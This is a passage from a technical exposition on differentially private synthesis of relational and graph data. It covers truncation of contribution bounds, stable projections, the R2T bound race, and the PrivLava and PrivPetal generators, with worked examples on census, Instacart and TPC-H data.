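A low bound affects the heavy customers' data most. Their share of the orders falls from 34% before truncation to 5% after sampling at τ = 4. If they buy different things from everyone else, the categories they prefer shrink much more than average. In the earlier example, one customer placed 50 of the 60 orders for diabetes supplies. At τ = 4, at most 14 of those orders would remain.

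*PrivLava* argues that truncation with a reasonably large τ removes only outliers and does little harm to the data's fidelity. That may be true of overall averages, but the outliers can be the people an analyst most wants to study. In PrivateSQL's example, truncation drops large households, which would make figures on overcrowding less accurate. Unlike row-level privacy, truncation gives the people with the most rows the same ε as everyone else, but it does this largely by leaving out their data.

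### Why deleting well-connected people fails

The methods above rely on each order having one owner, so that truncating one customer's orders does not affect anyone else's. But a friendship belongs to two people, so truncating one person's friendships also removes them from others. Kasiviswanathan, Nissim and colleagues (2013) found in *Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy* that reducing a graph's maximum degree (the most edges at any node) below a threshold can itself be very sensitive to a single node.

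In the shop's small friendship network, customers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 3 and 4 are friends. Suppose, for example, that a fifth customer joins and befriends all four, and that the shop deletes every customer with more than τ = 2 friends before it counts friendships.

| Customer | Friends with Customer 5 present | Friends without Customer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (deleted) | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 (deleted) | 2 |
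| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 (deleted) | not in the data |
| **Friendships left** | **0** | **3** |

With Customer 5 in the data, Customers 1 and 3 are over the limit and are removed, which leaves no friendships. Without Customer 5, nobody is over the limit and all three friendships stay. One person therefore changes the count by 3, but the noise is only enough to hide a change of 2.

Adding one customer can change the truncated count by as much as the size of the network. If 1,000 customers form a ring in which everyone has two friends, the truncated count is 1,000. If one more customer joins and is friends with everybody, the count drops to zero. At ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 4, which is too small to hide whether that customer is present. Dong and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that PrivateSQL's truncation does not satisfy differential privacy when a query joins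 a table of people to itself, as a count of friendships does.

### Stable projections

One repair removes fractions of edges instead of whole people. Each edge e gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and a linear program, which is a standard optimisation method, solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_e w_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \text{ at } v} w_e \le \tau \text{ for every node } v.$$

The shop publishes the maximum plus Laplace noise of scale τ/ε. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues devised projections of this kind for counting edges, triangles and other small patterns. Dong and colleagues extended the approach to a broad class of database queries.

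Adding or removing one person changes the maximum by at most τ. When a person joins, the old weights still satisfy every constraint if the new edges get weight zero, so the maximum cannot fall. It also cannot rise by more than τ, because deleting that person's edges from an optimal weighting of the larger graph removes a total weight of at most τ and leaves valid weights for the smaller graph.

In the example, adding Customer 5 raises the maximum from 3 to 5, a difference of exactly τ. The best solution keeps Customer 5's friendships with Customers 2 and 4 and drops the other two. For the ring of 1,000, the newcomer raises the maximum from 1,000 to only 1,001. Weights can also be fractional. Four people who are all friends with one another have three friends each, so at τ = 2 each of their six friendships gets a weight of 2/3, for a total of 4, whereas deleting everyone over the limit would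 leave no friendships.

A linear program gives a stable number, but a graph generator often needs a graph to measure. *Publishing Graph Degree Distribution with Node Differential Privacy* (Day, Li and Lyu, 2016) builds one by going through the real edges in a fixed order and adding each edge only if both of its ends still have fewer than τ edges. If the shop starts with its three original friendships, it adds all of them, then adds Customer 5's links to 2 and 4 and skips the links to 1 and 3, which already have τ edges. A newcomer's edge can take the place of a later edge and set off a chain of replacements, but each chain changes the number of edges by at most one, and a newcomer can start at most τ chains. This argument works only if the order does not depend on who is present.

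Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also found a way to keep the simple deletion of high-degree nodes, by adding more noise where deletion is unstable. The noise cannot depend directly on how unstable the real graph is, since the noise level would then leak information. Instead they use a smooth bound,

$$S(G) = \max_{t \ge 0}\; e^{-\beta t} \cdot LS_t(G),$$

where LS_t(G) is the largest change that one person can cause in any graph within t people of the real one, and β is a small constant tied to ε. Neighbouring graphs then have bounds within a factor of e^β of each other, which is close enough to hide. The ring of 1,000 has a very large bound because everyone sits exactly at the limit. A network with few people near the limit needs much less noise. With this method, any private algorithm for low-degree graphs can run on any graph, with a loss of accuracy that depends on how many well-connected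 people the graph contains.

### A race between candidate bounds

The best value of τ depends on how many rows people really have, which is private information. *DP-S4S* (2026) points out that setting τ to the largest contribution in the actual data would itself violate differential privacy. Choosing τ privately can also be useless in practice. Dong and colleagues prove that an earlier method by Tao and others has an error almost as large as if τ were set to the maximum conceivable contribution.

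Their own method, which they first published in *R2T* (2022), short for "race to the top", tries many bounds at once. It needs a ceiling G on what one entity could contribute, but the ceiling can be generous. For each τ = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to G, it computes the truncated answer Q(τ), adds noise and subtracts a penalty:

$$\tilde Q(\tau) = Q(\tau) + \text{Lap}\!\left(\frac{\tau \log_2 G}{\varepsilon}\right) - \frac{\tau \log_2 G}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\log_2 G}{\beta}.$$

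Here β is the accepted probability of a poor answer and has no effect on privacy. The method publishes the largest of these values, or the answer for τ = 0 if that is larger. The log₂ G candidates split the privacy budget ε equally, and picking the largest is post-processing.

Without the penalty, the largest candidate would usually be the one with the largest positive noise. The penalty is big enough that, with high probability, every candidate ends up below the true answer, so the highest candidate is also the closest. Candidates fall further below the true answer when their bound is so low that it discards too much data or so high that it carries a large penalty.

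Dong and colleagues work through an example on a graph with 8,103 nodes and 9,992 edges, with G = 1,024, ε = 1 and β = 0.1. They use the linear program for Q(τ) and, for illustration, let the noise alternate between −1 and +1 times its scale.

| τ | Truncated count | Noise | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,222 | −20 | 92 | 7,110 |
| 4 | 9,444 | +40 | 184 | 9,300 |
| 8 | 9,888 | −80 | 368 | **9,440** |
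| 16 | 9,976 | +160 | 737 | 9,399 |
| 32 | 9,992 | −320 | 1,474 | 8,198 |
| 64 | 9,992 | +640 | 2,947 | 7,685 |

The published count is 9,440, about 5.5% too low. Plain Laplace noise scaled to the ceiling would have an average size of 1,024, so the race roughly halves the error here. It helps much more when the ceiling is loose. If G were about a million, the plain noise would average a million in size, while the race would have 20 candidates instead of ten, and the best of them would be about 9,040 before noise.

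On five real networks at ε = 0.8, the race counted edges with errors between 0.006% and 0.56%. The older method, which deletes high-degree nodes and adds smooth-sensitivity noise, had errors between 59% and 1,410%. The comparison somewhat favors the race, because the older method has no rule for choosing its threshold and the experimenters picked one at random from the powers of two. But anyone using the older method would also have to supply such a rule.

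A synthetic data generator cannot simply adopt the race, because it returns only one number, without the τ that produced it. The 2024 paper's second method, OPT2, does select a bound. For each candidate, it estimates how many people would have to be removed from the data for everyone left to be within the bound. One person changes that number by at most 1, so it needs little noise, and the search stops at the first candidate for which the number is close to zero. OPT2 needs no ceiling, but it spends two-thirds of the budget on the search, which leaves the final answer with noise of scale 3τ/ε. On the friendship network of the music service Deezer, it cut the error in the edge count from 0.54% to 0.33%, but took 165 seconds instead of 12.

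### Bounds read off the real data

For the main experiments in *PrivLava*, Cai and colleagues set τ to the 99% quantile of the real group sizes, such as the number of people in each household, without computing it privately. Their theory treats τ as a constant fixed in advance, which a data owner might know from experience. In a footnote, they say that an owner without such knowledge could compute an approximate quantile with a differentially private algorithm.

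The stated ε therefore covers everything the generator does once it has τ, but not the step that produced τ. In the worst case, that step can reveal with certainty that a person is in the data. Suppose 9,900 of the shop's customers have 4 orders and 100 have 40. Exactly 99% have 4 or fewer, so τ = 4. If one more customer with 40 orders joins, the share falls just below 99% and τ jumps to 40. A generator that never gives a synthetic customer more than τ orders can now produce one with 30, which was impossible before. Seeing one such customer in the output would prove to a well-informed attacker that the newcomer is in the data. No finite ε allows an output to go from impossible to possible unless δ is at least as large as the probability of that output.

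This is a flaw in the guarantee, but it is unlikely to leak information. Household sizes are small whole numbers, and in a census of several hundred thousand households, adding one more will almost never change the quantile. If a statistical office had chosen the same τ from public knowledge, the accuracy results would be the same and the guarantee would be complete. Other research makes similar assumptions. For instance, *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) assumes that the number of records per user is known. That may suit a study of averages, but a shop's data should also protect each customer's number of orders.

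When nobody can justify a public τ, part of the privacy budget must be used to choose one. PrivateSQL reserves a share of its ε for learning thresholds. Wilson and colleagues use half the budget to find limits for the values in a sum when the analyst gives none. Their engine sorts the values into 64 bins by powers of two, adds noise to each bin's count and takes the highest bin that clearly contains data.

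The accuracy lost by choosing the limit privately depends mainly on the number of entities. *PrivLava*'s California census data has 616,115 households, so about 6,200 lie above the 99% quantile of household size. A histogram of household sizes has a sensitivity of 1, since each household falls into one bin. If the total ε is 1 and the histogram uses 0.01 of it, the noise in each bin has scale 100. Even summed over 20 bins, this noise would typically move the quantile by only about a tenth of a percentage point. With the remaining 0.99, the other steps would need only about 1% more noise.

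For the shop with 500 heavy customers and a total ε of 0.1, using 1% of the budget would give noise of scale 1,000, which would hide the heavy customers entirely. Using half the budget reduces the scale to 20, which is low enough to detect them, but doubles the noise in every cell of the marginal. The 99% quantile would still be a poor bound for single cells. It gives τ = 40, because 5% of customers have 40 orders, and even with the whole budget, the error per cell is more than twice that of τ = 4. A quantile depends only on how many rows people have, but the best bound also depends on ε and on the sums that analysts will compute.

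## Generating parent and child tables from noisy marginals

A contribution bound limits how much noise the measurements need, but a generator must also keep the members of a household together. In *Synthesizing Relational Data with Differential Privacy*, a talk on the work behind PrivLava, Xiao sees two problems with an obvious approach, which adds summary columns to the household table, such as the number of members and their average age, then synthesises households and people separately and places each person in a household that fits. Describing a household adequately takes too many summary columns, and matching people to households is difficult.

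PrivLava and its 2025 successor PrivPetal avoid the matching step by generating each household together with its members. PrivLava assigns each household a hidden type and draws its members according to that type. PrivPetal puts all members of a household side by side in one wide row and fills in the columns one at a time. Three households from the *PrivPetal* paper will illustrate both methods.

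| Household | Owns its home | Members (age, employed or not) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 40 yes, 35 yes, 12 no, 10 no |
| 2 | No | 55 no, 60 no, 25 yes |
| 3 | Yes | 30 yes, 25 yes |

### PrivLava's hidden types

PrivLava assumes that each household has an unrecorded type z, such as "young couple" or "parents with children". The model draws a type with probability p_Z(z), then a household size with probability p_size(s | z), then s members, each from the same distribution p(t | z). A household G therefore has probability

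$$p(G) = \sum_z p_Z(z)\; p_{\text{size}}(|G| \mid z) \prod_{t \in G} p(t \mid z).$$

Members are independent given the type, so any correlation between them comes from the type. A model with only one type would group people at random.

The generator has to estimate these distributions without knowing any household's type. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between guessing the types and refitting the model to the guesses. Suppose that the model has two types, that employment is the only column, and that a few rounds have produced these estimates:

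| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of 2, 3 or 4 members | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Chance that a member is employed | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The next round begins by guessing each household's type. For household 2, with one employed member out of three, type A gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.025 and type B gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009. Type A is about 28 times as likely, so household 2 gets type A. The same calculation puts household 1 in type A and household 3 in type B.

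PrivLava then makes three kinds of counts and adds Gaussian noise to each:

- households of each type (two of type A, one of type B);
- households of each type and size;
- people by type and by the values of one or more columns (type A has three employed people and four others, type B has two employed people).

Cai and colleagues call the tables of people *latent marginals* because one of their columns is hidden. PrivLava uses the first two kinds of counts to compute new values for p_Z and p_size. To estimate p(t | z), it fits a graphical model to the latent marginals and to ordinary marginals of the members table, much as in the single-table recipe.

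PrivLava never publishes the guessed types. It guesses each household's type using only that household's members and the noisy model from the previous round. Removing household 1 therefore doesn't change the guesses for households 2 and 3 in the current round, so the noise only has to hide household 1's contribution to the counts.

The full algorithm uses two hidden attributes instead of one, which gives it more choice of marginals. It starts by pairing every column of the members table with each hidden attribute and runs six rounds of EM. To find patterns that the model has missed, it samples 400 candidate sets of columns, takes noisy measurements of how far the model's predictions are from the real counts, and adds latent marginals for the sets with the largest errors. It then runs one more round of EM, and does the whole search twice.

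Finally, PrivLava adds the guessed types to the household table as extra columns and fits a private single-table model to it. To generate data, it draws a household row with its type, then a size for that type, then the members. Each new member receives the key of the new household, so every link is valid. In the paper, sizes start at one, so a shop would need a separate type for customers who have never ordered, such as Customer 4.

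### Why the cost contains τ²

PrivLava protects all its measurements with Gaussian noise, which makes the accounting simple. A measurement with L2 sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ costs (Δ/σ)². These costs add up to a total γ², and the whole procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\gamma}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\right) \le \delta,$$

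where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m latent marginals, T rounds of EM cost

$$T\mu^2\left(\frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sigma_\ell^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{size}}^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_z^2}\right).$$

The three σ's are the noise levels for the latent marginals, the sizes and the types. The factor μ is the number of groups of child rows that one entity can affect. It is 1 when the entity is a household and the child rows are its members.

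The contribution bound τ appears only in the first term because only the latent marginals are counts of people. Removing household 1 lowers two cells of the employment marginal by 2 each. Removing a household of four working adults would lower one cell by 4. In general, one household can change a single cell by up to τ, so the sensitivity is τ and the first term contains τ². The other two terms are based on counts of households, which change by only 1 when one household is removed.

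PrivLava allocates 20% of a foreign key's share of γ² to ordinary marginals of the child table, 75% to EM and 5% to the search for missed patterns. Within EM, 80% goes to the latent marginals (60% of the key's share), 16% to the sizes and 4% to the types. Cai and colleagues chose these percentages by trial on several datasets and do not claim that they are optimal.

California's census data illustrate how much noise this implies. They cover 616,115 households and 1,690,642 people, with 23 columns about each person. Suppose that ε = 1, δ = 1/1,690,642 and no household has more than seven members. The six initial rounds measure 46 latent marginals each, and the two later rounds measure slightly more, for a total of about 385 noisy tables. Even if the household table used none of the privacy budget, the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 770 people.

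PrivLava accepts a latent marginal only if its average cell is at least 20 times the expected size of the noise. Here the minimum is about 12,300 people per cell, which allows about 138 cells. An age column with 20 bands could then be combined with at most six values of a hidden attribute. A region with a tenth of the population would be limited to about 14 cells, too few to link the age column to the hidden attribute. Cai and colleagues call this need for large datasets the method's main limitation.

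### PrivPetal's wide rows

In *PrivPetal*, Cai and colleagues argue that PrivLava's repeated rounds of EM use a lot of privacy budget, especially for diverse data that need many types. PrivPetal has no hidden types and starts from a *flattened relation*, a table with one row per household. The row for household 1 holds the age and employment of all four members, followed by the household's own columns and its size. Household 2 has only three members, so the columns for a fourth are empty.

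A single-table generator would work poorly on such a table. With up to seven members per household and 23 columns for each, the California table would have 161 columns just for the members. The order of the members is also arbitrary. The 40-year-old in household 1 need not be "member 1", so a marginal on the first member's age and home ownership would partly measure the order of data entry.

PrivPetal therefore takes its measurements from a second kind of table, the *permutation relation*. For each household size, this table lists every ordered selection of a few members. With selections of two, household 2 produces six rows. One lists the 55-year-old followed by the 60-year-old, another lists the same two in reverse order, and the remaining four cover the other two pairs. Household 1 produces 12 rows and household 3 produces two. For selections of o members, a household of s members produces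 s!/(s − o)! rows, or s! rows if it has fewer than o. The census experiments use o = 3.

PrivPetal then divides each household's contribution by the number of rows it produced. The result for the employment of two members is:

| Household | Rows | Both employed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
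| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every household now contributes exactly 1 in total, however many members it has. Adding or removing a household changes a marginal by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1 instead of τ.

This division would distort the data if households of different sizes shared a marginal, because a person in a large household would count for less than a person who lives alone. PrivPetal avoids this by keeping a separate marginal for each household size. Within the marginal for four-person households, everyone has the same weight, and multiplying a count of single members by four gives the number of people.

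### How much normalisation helps

Normalisation improves the ratio of signal to noise by less than a factor of τ, because PrivLava's counts are larger than the normalised ones. If every household had exactly seven members, a count of people would be seven times as large as a count of households and would need seven times as much noise, so normalising would gain nothing. The gain depends on how much larger the largest household is than the average one. California has 2.7 people per household, so with τ = 7 the ratio improves by a factor of about 2.6.

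The gain is larger, a factor of about 6.9, for the shop where most customers have placed 4 orders but a few have placed 40, because the average there is 5.8 orders. Normalisation also avoids the choice between truncating the heavy customers' orders and adding ten times as much noise.

Household size still affects PrivPetal's noise indirectly, through the number of measurements. For two tables, the part of the cost that pays for the models is

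$$N d \left(\frac{k}{\sigma_h^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_M^2}\right),$$

where N is the size of the largest household and d is the number of columns about each member. PrivPetal builds models for each of these N × d columns, and for each column it may measure one new marginal with noise σ_M. To choose that marginal, it scores k candidates with noise σ_h. With a fixed budget, σ_M therefore grows with the square root of N, whereas the noise in PrivLava's latent marginals grows in proportion to τ. Like τ, N has to come from public knowledge or a private estimate if the guarantee is to be complete.

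Under the same assumptions for California, PrivPetal's noise would have a standard deviation of about 92 households per cell. This assumes that half the budget goes to an initial collection of marginals, a share the paper describes as typical. Relative to the total counts, the noise is about a third as large as PrivLava's. However, PrivPetal also splits each marginal by household size, which leaves fewer households in each cell.

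To limit that loss, PrivPetal can pool rare sizes. In the census experiments, it sums the counts for all households with five or more members, adds noise once, and scales the result to the noisy number of households of each size. Pooling reduces the noise, but the measurements no longer show how five-person households differ from nine-person households.

### Filling in the columns

PrivPetal generates data as follows:

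1. Synthesise the household table, with household size as one of its columns. Every marginal in this step includes the size.
2. Measure how strongly each pair of columns is related. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real counts and the counts one would expect if the columns were independent. PrivPetal adds noise to every score.
3. Take the first column of the first member and select the columns already filled in that have the strongest relation to it.
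4. Build a graphical model of these columns for each household size, mainly from marginals that earlier steps have measured. Add one new marginal where the model fits badly.
5. Draw a value of the column for every synthetic household, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next column until every member is complete.
6. Split each wide row into one household row and its member rows, with matching keys.

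In the paper's example, the model relates the employment of a third household member to the employment of the first two members, the third member's age and whether the household owns its home. This takes only three marginals. One covers the employment of two members, and it applies to every pair because the order of members has no meaning. The other two cover age with employment and home ownership with employment. If a synthetic three-person household resembles household 2 so far, with two older people out of work and a 25-year-old, the model will probably make the 25-year-old employed.

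Unlike PrivLava, PrivPetal can directly measure how two members' attributes are related, for example by including both partners' ages in one marginal. PrivLava might learn one type for couples in their twenties and another for retired couples, but it draws the partners' ages independently within each type. Adding types would narrow the age range within each one, but it would also add cells to every latent marginal.

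### Chains, public tables and two parents

Suppose the shop again has a Returns table with keys to Orders. PrivLava starts at the bottom of the chain by giving each order a type that describes its returns. It treats that type as a column of Orders, then gives each customer a type that describes their orders. It generates customers first, then orders, then returns. PrivPetal needs no types and works from the top down.

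If each customer has at most four orders and each order has at most three returns (μ = 4 and τ = 3 in PrivLava's formula), one customer can change a cell in PrivLava's latent marginal on returns by 12. PrivPetal normalises the returns of each order to a total of 1, so the customer can change the corresponding marginal by at most 4. The sensitivity still depends on the number of orders per customer, but no longer on the number of returns per order.

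Private rows can also refer to a public table. If every order refers to a store and the list of stores is public, the generator should keep the real stores and attach synthetic orders to them. PrivLava fits a private model of how store types relate to the public columns and uses it to infer a type for each store, because using the types it inferred from the real orders would leak information about those orders. PrivPetal uses the public rows directly as the completed part of the wide table.

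A table with two parents is harder to generate. For example, an order item may belong to both an order and a product. Both generators first create the items for one parent, such as the orders. They then assign each product a group of these existing items, without reusing any, so every item ends up with one order and one product. Neither generator models orders and products together, so they preserve a link between the two only if the item's own columns reflect it. If customers in York buy unusually expensive products, the synthetic data can preserve that pattern only if items have a price or a similar column.

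### Accuracy on census, grocery and benchmark data

The main experiments in both papers use the California census data and a larger census database for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, with 1,911,412 households and 4,297,133 people. Each test query counts households of a given size that satisfy a household-level condition and contain one or two people who satisfy further conditions. For example, a query might count three-person households that own their home and include both an employed person and someone over 60. Queries about two people test whether the generator puts the right people together in the same household.

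The *PrivLava* experiments average the relative error over 10,000 random queries, and those in *PrivPetal* repeat this over ten runs. Both divide each error by the true count or by 1% of all households, whichever is larger. This prevents tiny counts from dominating the average, but it also understates relative error for small groups. In the California data, 1% is about 6,160 households, so if the true count is 100 and the synthetic data give 716, the recorded error is only 10%.

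Three single-table generators, PrivMRF, PrivBayes and PB-PGM, serve as baselines. Each uses 80% of the budget to synthesise the tables separately and 20% to measure group sizes, then links the rows at random. A fourth baseline, Denorm, appears only in *PrivLava*. It joins the two tables, synthesises the result as one table, sorts the synthetic people by their household columns and cuts the sorted list into households. People in the same household thus have similar household data, but Denorm does not ensure that they could plausibly be related.

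PrivLava had clearly lower errors than all four baselines on both census databases, with Denorm in second place. A larger ε improved PrivLava but hardly helped the baselines. Their errors must therefore come mostly from the random links rather than the noise, so separate synthesis would not work well for these queries at any ε.

PrivPetal had much lower errors than PrivLava and the random-link baselines in experiments with budgets from ε = 0.2 to ε = 3.2. Its lead over PrivLava was large at ε = 1.6 and 3.2, where noise matters less, so adding less noise is probably not the whole explanation. PrivPetal also measures pairs and triples of members directly, which would account for the rest. In the California data, it came closest to the real correlations, both between household and personal columns and between members of the same household.

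Both papers set δ to 1/n, where n is the number of rows in the child table. For California this is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. This is below the usual limit of one over the number of protected units, here households, but only by a factor of 2.7, the ratio of people to households.

The *PrivPetal* experiments add data from the grocery delivery service Instacart, with about 200,000 users and 3,000,000 orders. The queries follow the same pattern as those on households, but pair users with orders or orders with products. Because a user has many orders, almost any loose condition would hold for at least one of them, so the experiments use much narrower conditions. PrivPetal again had substantially lower errors than PrivLava and the other baselines.

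The standard TPC-H benchmark assigns foreign keys uniformly at random, so a generator that links rows at random would do perfectly well on it. To make it a useful test for *PrivLava*, Cai and colleagues made prices depend on the type and brand of the part, gave 40% of each year's orders to a random 15% of customers, and made the number of items in an order depend on the year. The *PrivPetal* version changes quantities instead of prices and makes urgent orders more likely to be shipped by air.

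PrivLava had lower errors than its baselines on eight standard TPC-H queries, in most cases by a wide margin. It did noticeably worse at small ε on queries that depend on few rows, such as one that includes a value based on about 400 rows, or 0.01% of the order items. PrivPetal did better than PrivLava on most of the queries, especially at ε = 0.2 and 0.4. The two were close on a query that mainly depends on how many items each order has, which both capture well. They were also close at large ε on a query that involves both parents of an order item, where both rely on the same pool of existing rows.

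These results are good evidence that separate synthesis is inadequate and that PrivPetal improves on PrivLava. The size of the improvement is less certain outside these tests. Kuntai Cai and Xiaokui Xiao co-wrote both papers, and their methods can represent the correlations they added to TPC-H. The experiments also cover only counts, other aggregate queries and simple correlations. The *PrivPetal* paper leaves machine learning on the synthetic data to future work.

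### Who is protected in each test

The same ε protects different entities in these experiments.

| Data | Protected entity | Rows protected with it | Tables treated as public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Île-de-France | A household | Its members | None |
| Instacart | A user | All their orders and the products in them | The other three |
| Modified TPC-H | An order | Its items | Customers and five others |

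The census and Instacart tests use the kind of protection that most people would expect from entity-level privacy. Instacart is the more demanding case because a user can have up to 100 orders. PrivPetal normalises the products within each order, but one user can still affect 100 orders, so the noise on marginals that link orders to products must be 100 times as large as it would be if the entity were a single order and the rest of the budget stayed the same.

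The TPC-H test protects much less. Cai and colleagues make Orders the primary private table and treat the Customer table as public, so a company that followed this design would publish its customer list unchanged. Each order would have the stated ε, but by group privacy the bound for a customer with 40 orders would be 40 times as large. If the stated ε were 1.6, that customer's would be 64. The choice harms nobody here because the benchmark's customers are fictional, and the *PrivPetal* experiments may have needed the same design for a fair comparison. But the TPC-H results don't show how accurate either generator would be if it protected customers.

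Such a release could also mislead readers, because the generators attach synthetic orders to real customers' rows in a public table. Someone who looked up an acquaintance might think the purchases were real, when they only reflect what similar customers buy.

### Where the methods stop

Every extra foreign key takes a share of the privacy budget, so the noise grows with the number of keys even if the tables stay the same size. More columns also mean more marginals. Cai and colleagues recommend giving more of the budget to tables with many columns and to tables far down a chain, where one entity can affect more rows. For TPC-H, they gave half of PrivPetal's budget to the link from orders to customers because the Customer table is small, and a quarter to each of the other two private links. They based this split on table sizes to avoid tuning it on the private data.

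PrivPetal gives every row a unique primary key, points every foreign key at an existing row and draws only permitted values for each column, so the synthetic database always satisfies these rules. It satisfies other rules only as far as the marginals capture them. Even if a city always determines a region in the real data, noise can produce a synthetic customer in Leeds whose region is London.

PrivPetal also cannot enforce composite keys, which require a combination of columns to be unique. For example, a shop might allow only one row for each pair of order and product, with a column for the quantity, but the synthetic table could contain the same pair twice. Removing duplicates afterwards would not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it would change the number of items per order, which PrivPetal is designed to preserve.

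Both methods exclude private tables that depend on themselves, such as a staff table where each employee's row refers to a manager in the same table. They technically allow the shop's Friendships table, since both of its keys point to Customers and no customer row points back. A generator could treat Friendships as a table with two parents, creating rows for the first customer in each pair and then distributing the same rows among the second customers.

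That might roughly preserve how many friends people have, but no step measures whether two friends of the same customer also know each other. The generator could also pair a customer with themselves or list the same friendship twice. In a talk, Xiao called a table of friends an open problem because the model would have to capture the shape of the whole network. Alim and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) take a different approach, with an algorithm that can be combined with any existing private generator.

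## Many-to-many links and neural generators

A generator that creates each household and then its members relies on each person belonging to only one household. This does not hold for students and courses, because a student can take several courses and a course can have several students. If three students share a chemistry course, a generator that creates each student together with their courses will produce three chemistry courses with one student each. A generator that creates each course together with its students will instead duplicate students who take several courses.

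PrivLava and PrivPetal can match students to courses only through the enrolment table's own columns, and a linking table may have no columns besides its keys. *Synthetic Data Generation of Many-to-Many Datasets via Random Graph Generation* (2023), a post by the synthetic data company Hazy, gives the example of bank customers who can share accounts, with a linking table that contains only a customer key and an account key. PrivLava and PrivPetal would therefore pair these customers and accounts more or less at random.

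Another option is to join all the tables into one wide table, synthesise it and split the result. Alim and colleagues illustrate its problems using an example of students and teachers. Students whose teacher is not currently teaching leave empty cells that look like missing data. After the split, two rows with the same student details could describe one student or two. A teacher with 200 students also appears in 200 rows, so hiding that teacher takes far more noise than hiding one row.

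### Learning which rows to link

Alim and colleagues leave the tables to existing private generators and learn only the links between them. They represent the links as a matrix with a row for each synthetic student, a column for each synthetic teacher, and a 1 wherever the two are linked. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Synthesise each table separately with any private single-table method.
2. Start with an arbitrary set of links. Compare the real and synthetic databases on cross-table marginals, which combine columns from both tables and give the share of links in each cell. The score of a marginal is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares.
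3. Pick a few marginals with the exponential mechanism, a private way of choosing from a list. It chooses at random, but the probability of each option grows exponentially with its score, so it favours the marginals that fit worst.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the real shares in those marginals.
5. Find a new matrix that fits all the noisy shares measured so far. For now, its entries can be any weights between 0 and 1.
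6. Round the weights to 0s and 1s, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose the synthetic tables contain two history students, one chemistry student, a history teacher and a chemistry teacher, and the database should have three links. The share of links between history students and the history teacher is the sum of two matrix entries divided by three. All the shares have this form, so step 5 is a standard least-squares problem:

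$$\min_b \left\| \tfrac{1}{m} Q b - \hat a \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le b_i \le 1, \;\; \sum_i b_i = m.$$

Here b lists the matrix entries, m is the number of synthetic links, Q records which entries count towards which share, and â contains the noisy shares. The solver takes small steps that reduce the error. After each step, it shifts all the entries by the same amount and clips them to the range 0 to 1, choosing the shift so that the clipped entries again add up to m.

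If the noisy shares are 60% for history students with the history teacher, 10% for history students with the chemistry teacher, 5% for the chemistry student with the history teacher and 25% for the chemistry student with the chemistry teacher, these weights fit them exactly:

| | History teacher | Chemistry teacher |
|---|---|---|
| History student 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| History student 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
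| Chemistry student | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Two simple rounding methods fail. Tossing a biased coin for each entry would give exactly three links only 49% of the time. Drawing entries in proportion to their weights and ignoring repeats gives the right number of links but changes their probabilities. For example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and two links to draw, the first link should always appear but does so only 83% of the time.

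Alim and colleagues' sampler keeps both the number of links and the probabilities correct. It goes through the weights row by row and groups consecutive ones as long as their total does not exceed 1. Here it forms five groups with totals of 0.90, 0.15, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.75. Three groups must supply one link each, so two must drop out. The five groups' probabilities of dropping out are 0.10, 0.85, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.25. Choosing which two drop out is a smaller version of the same problem, so the sampler calls itself until the choice is trivial. In 59% of runs, it links both history students to the history teacher and the chemistry student to the chemistry teacher.

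One-to-many links are easier. If each student belongs to one school, the weights in a student's row add up to 1, and the algorithm can draw a school for each student independently.

### The total budget and its assumptions

The paper's first theorem assumes that no record has more than d_max links. If the two tables use budgets of (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) and the links use (ε_rel, δ_rel), the whole database satisfies

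$$(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}},\; \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_{\text{rel}})\text{-differential privacy}.$$

One record can affect at most d_max of the m real links, so changing it moves a marginal's score by at most d_max/m, and the L2 sensitivity of the shares is √2 · d_max/m. The noise relative to the shares therefore grows with d_max and shrinks as the number of links increases.

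The proof does not protect the contents of a customer's orders. It also assumes that neighbouring databases have the same total number of links. Since these databases differ only in one record's links, that record must have the same number of links in both. The theorem therefore does not protect the number of courses a student takes. Adding noise to the number of links would probably fix this with little downside.

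### Results on film ratings and family links

The first test uses MovieLens, a set of ratings of 3,883 films by 6,040 users. Alim and colleagues trimmed the ratings so that no user or film had more than ten, which left 10,075 links, or fewer than two per user. The guarantee applies to this trimmed database. It would extend to the original only if the trimming were stable, and trimming links that each belong to two records can be very unstable.

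The second test uses US census data from IPUMS. The experimenters took 168,669 people, linked them to their parents and generated 10,000 synthetic people. They set d_max to 4 because the data record at most four parents per person. But parents are also linked to their children, so a mother with six children and two recorded parents has eight links, twice the assumed maximum. Her guarantee for the links is much weaker than stated unless the experimenters also limited the number of children.

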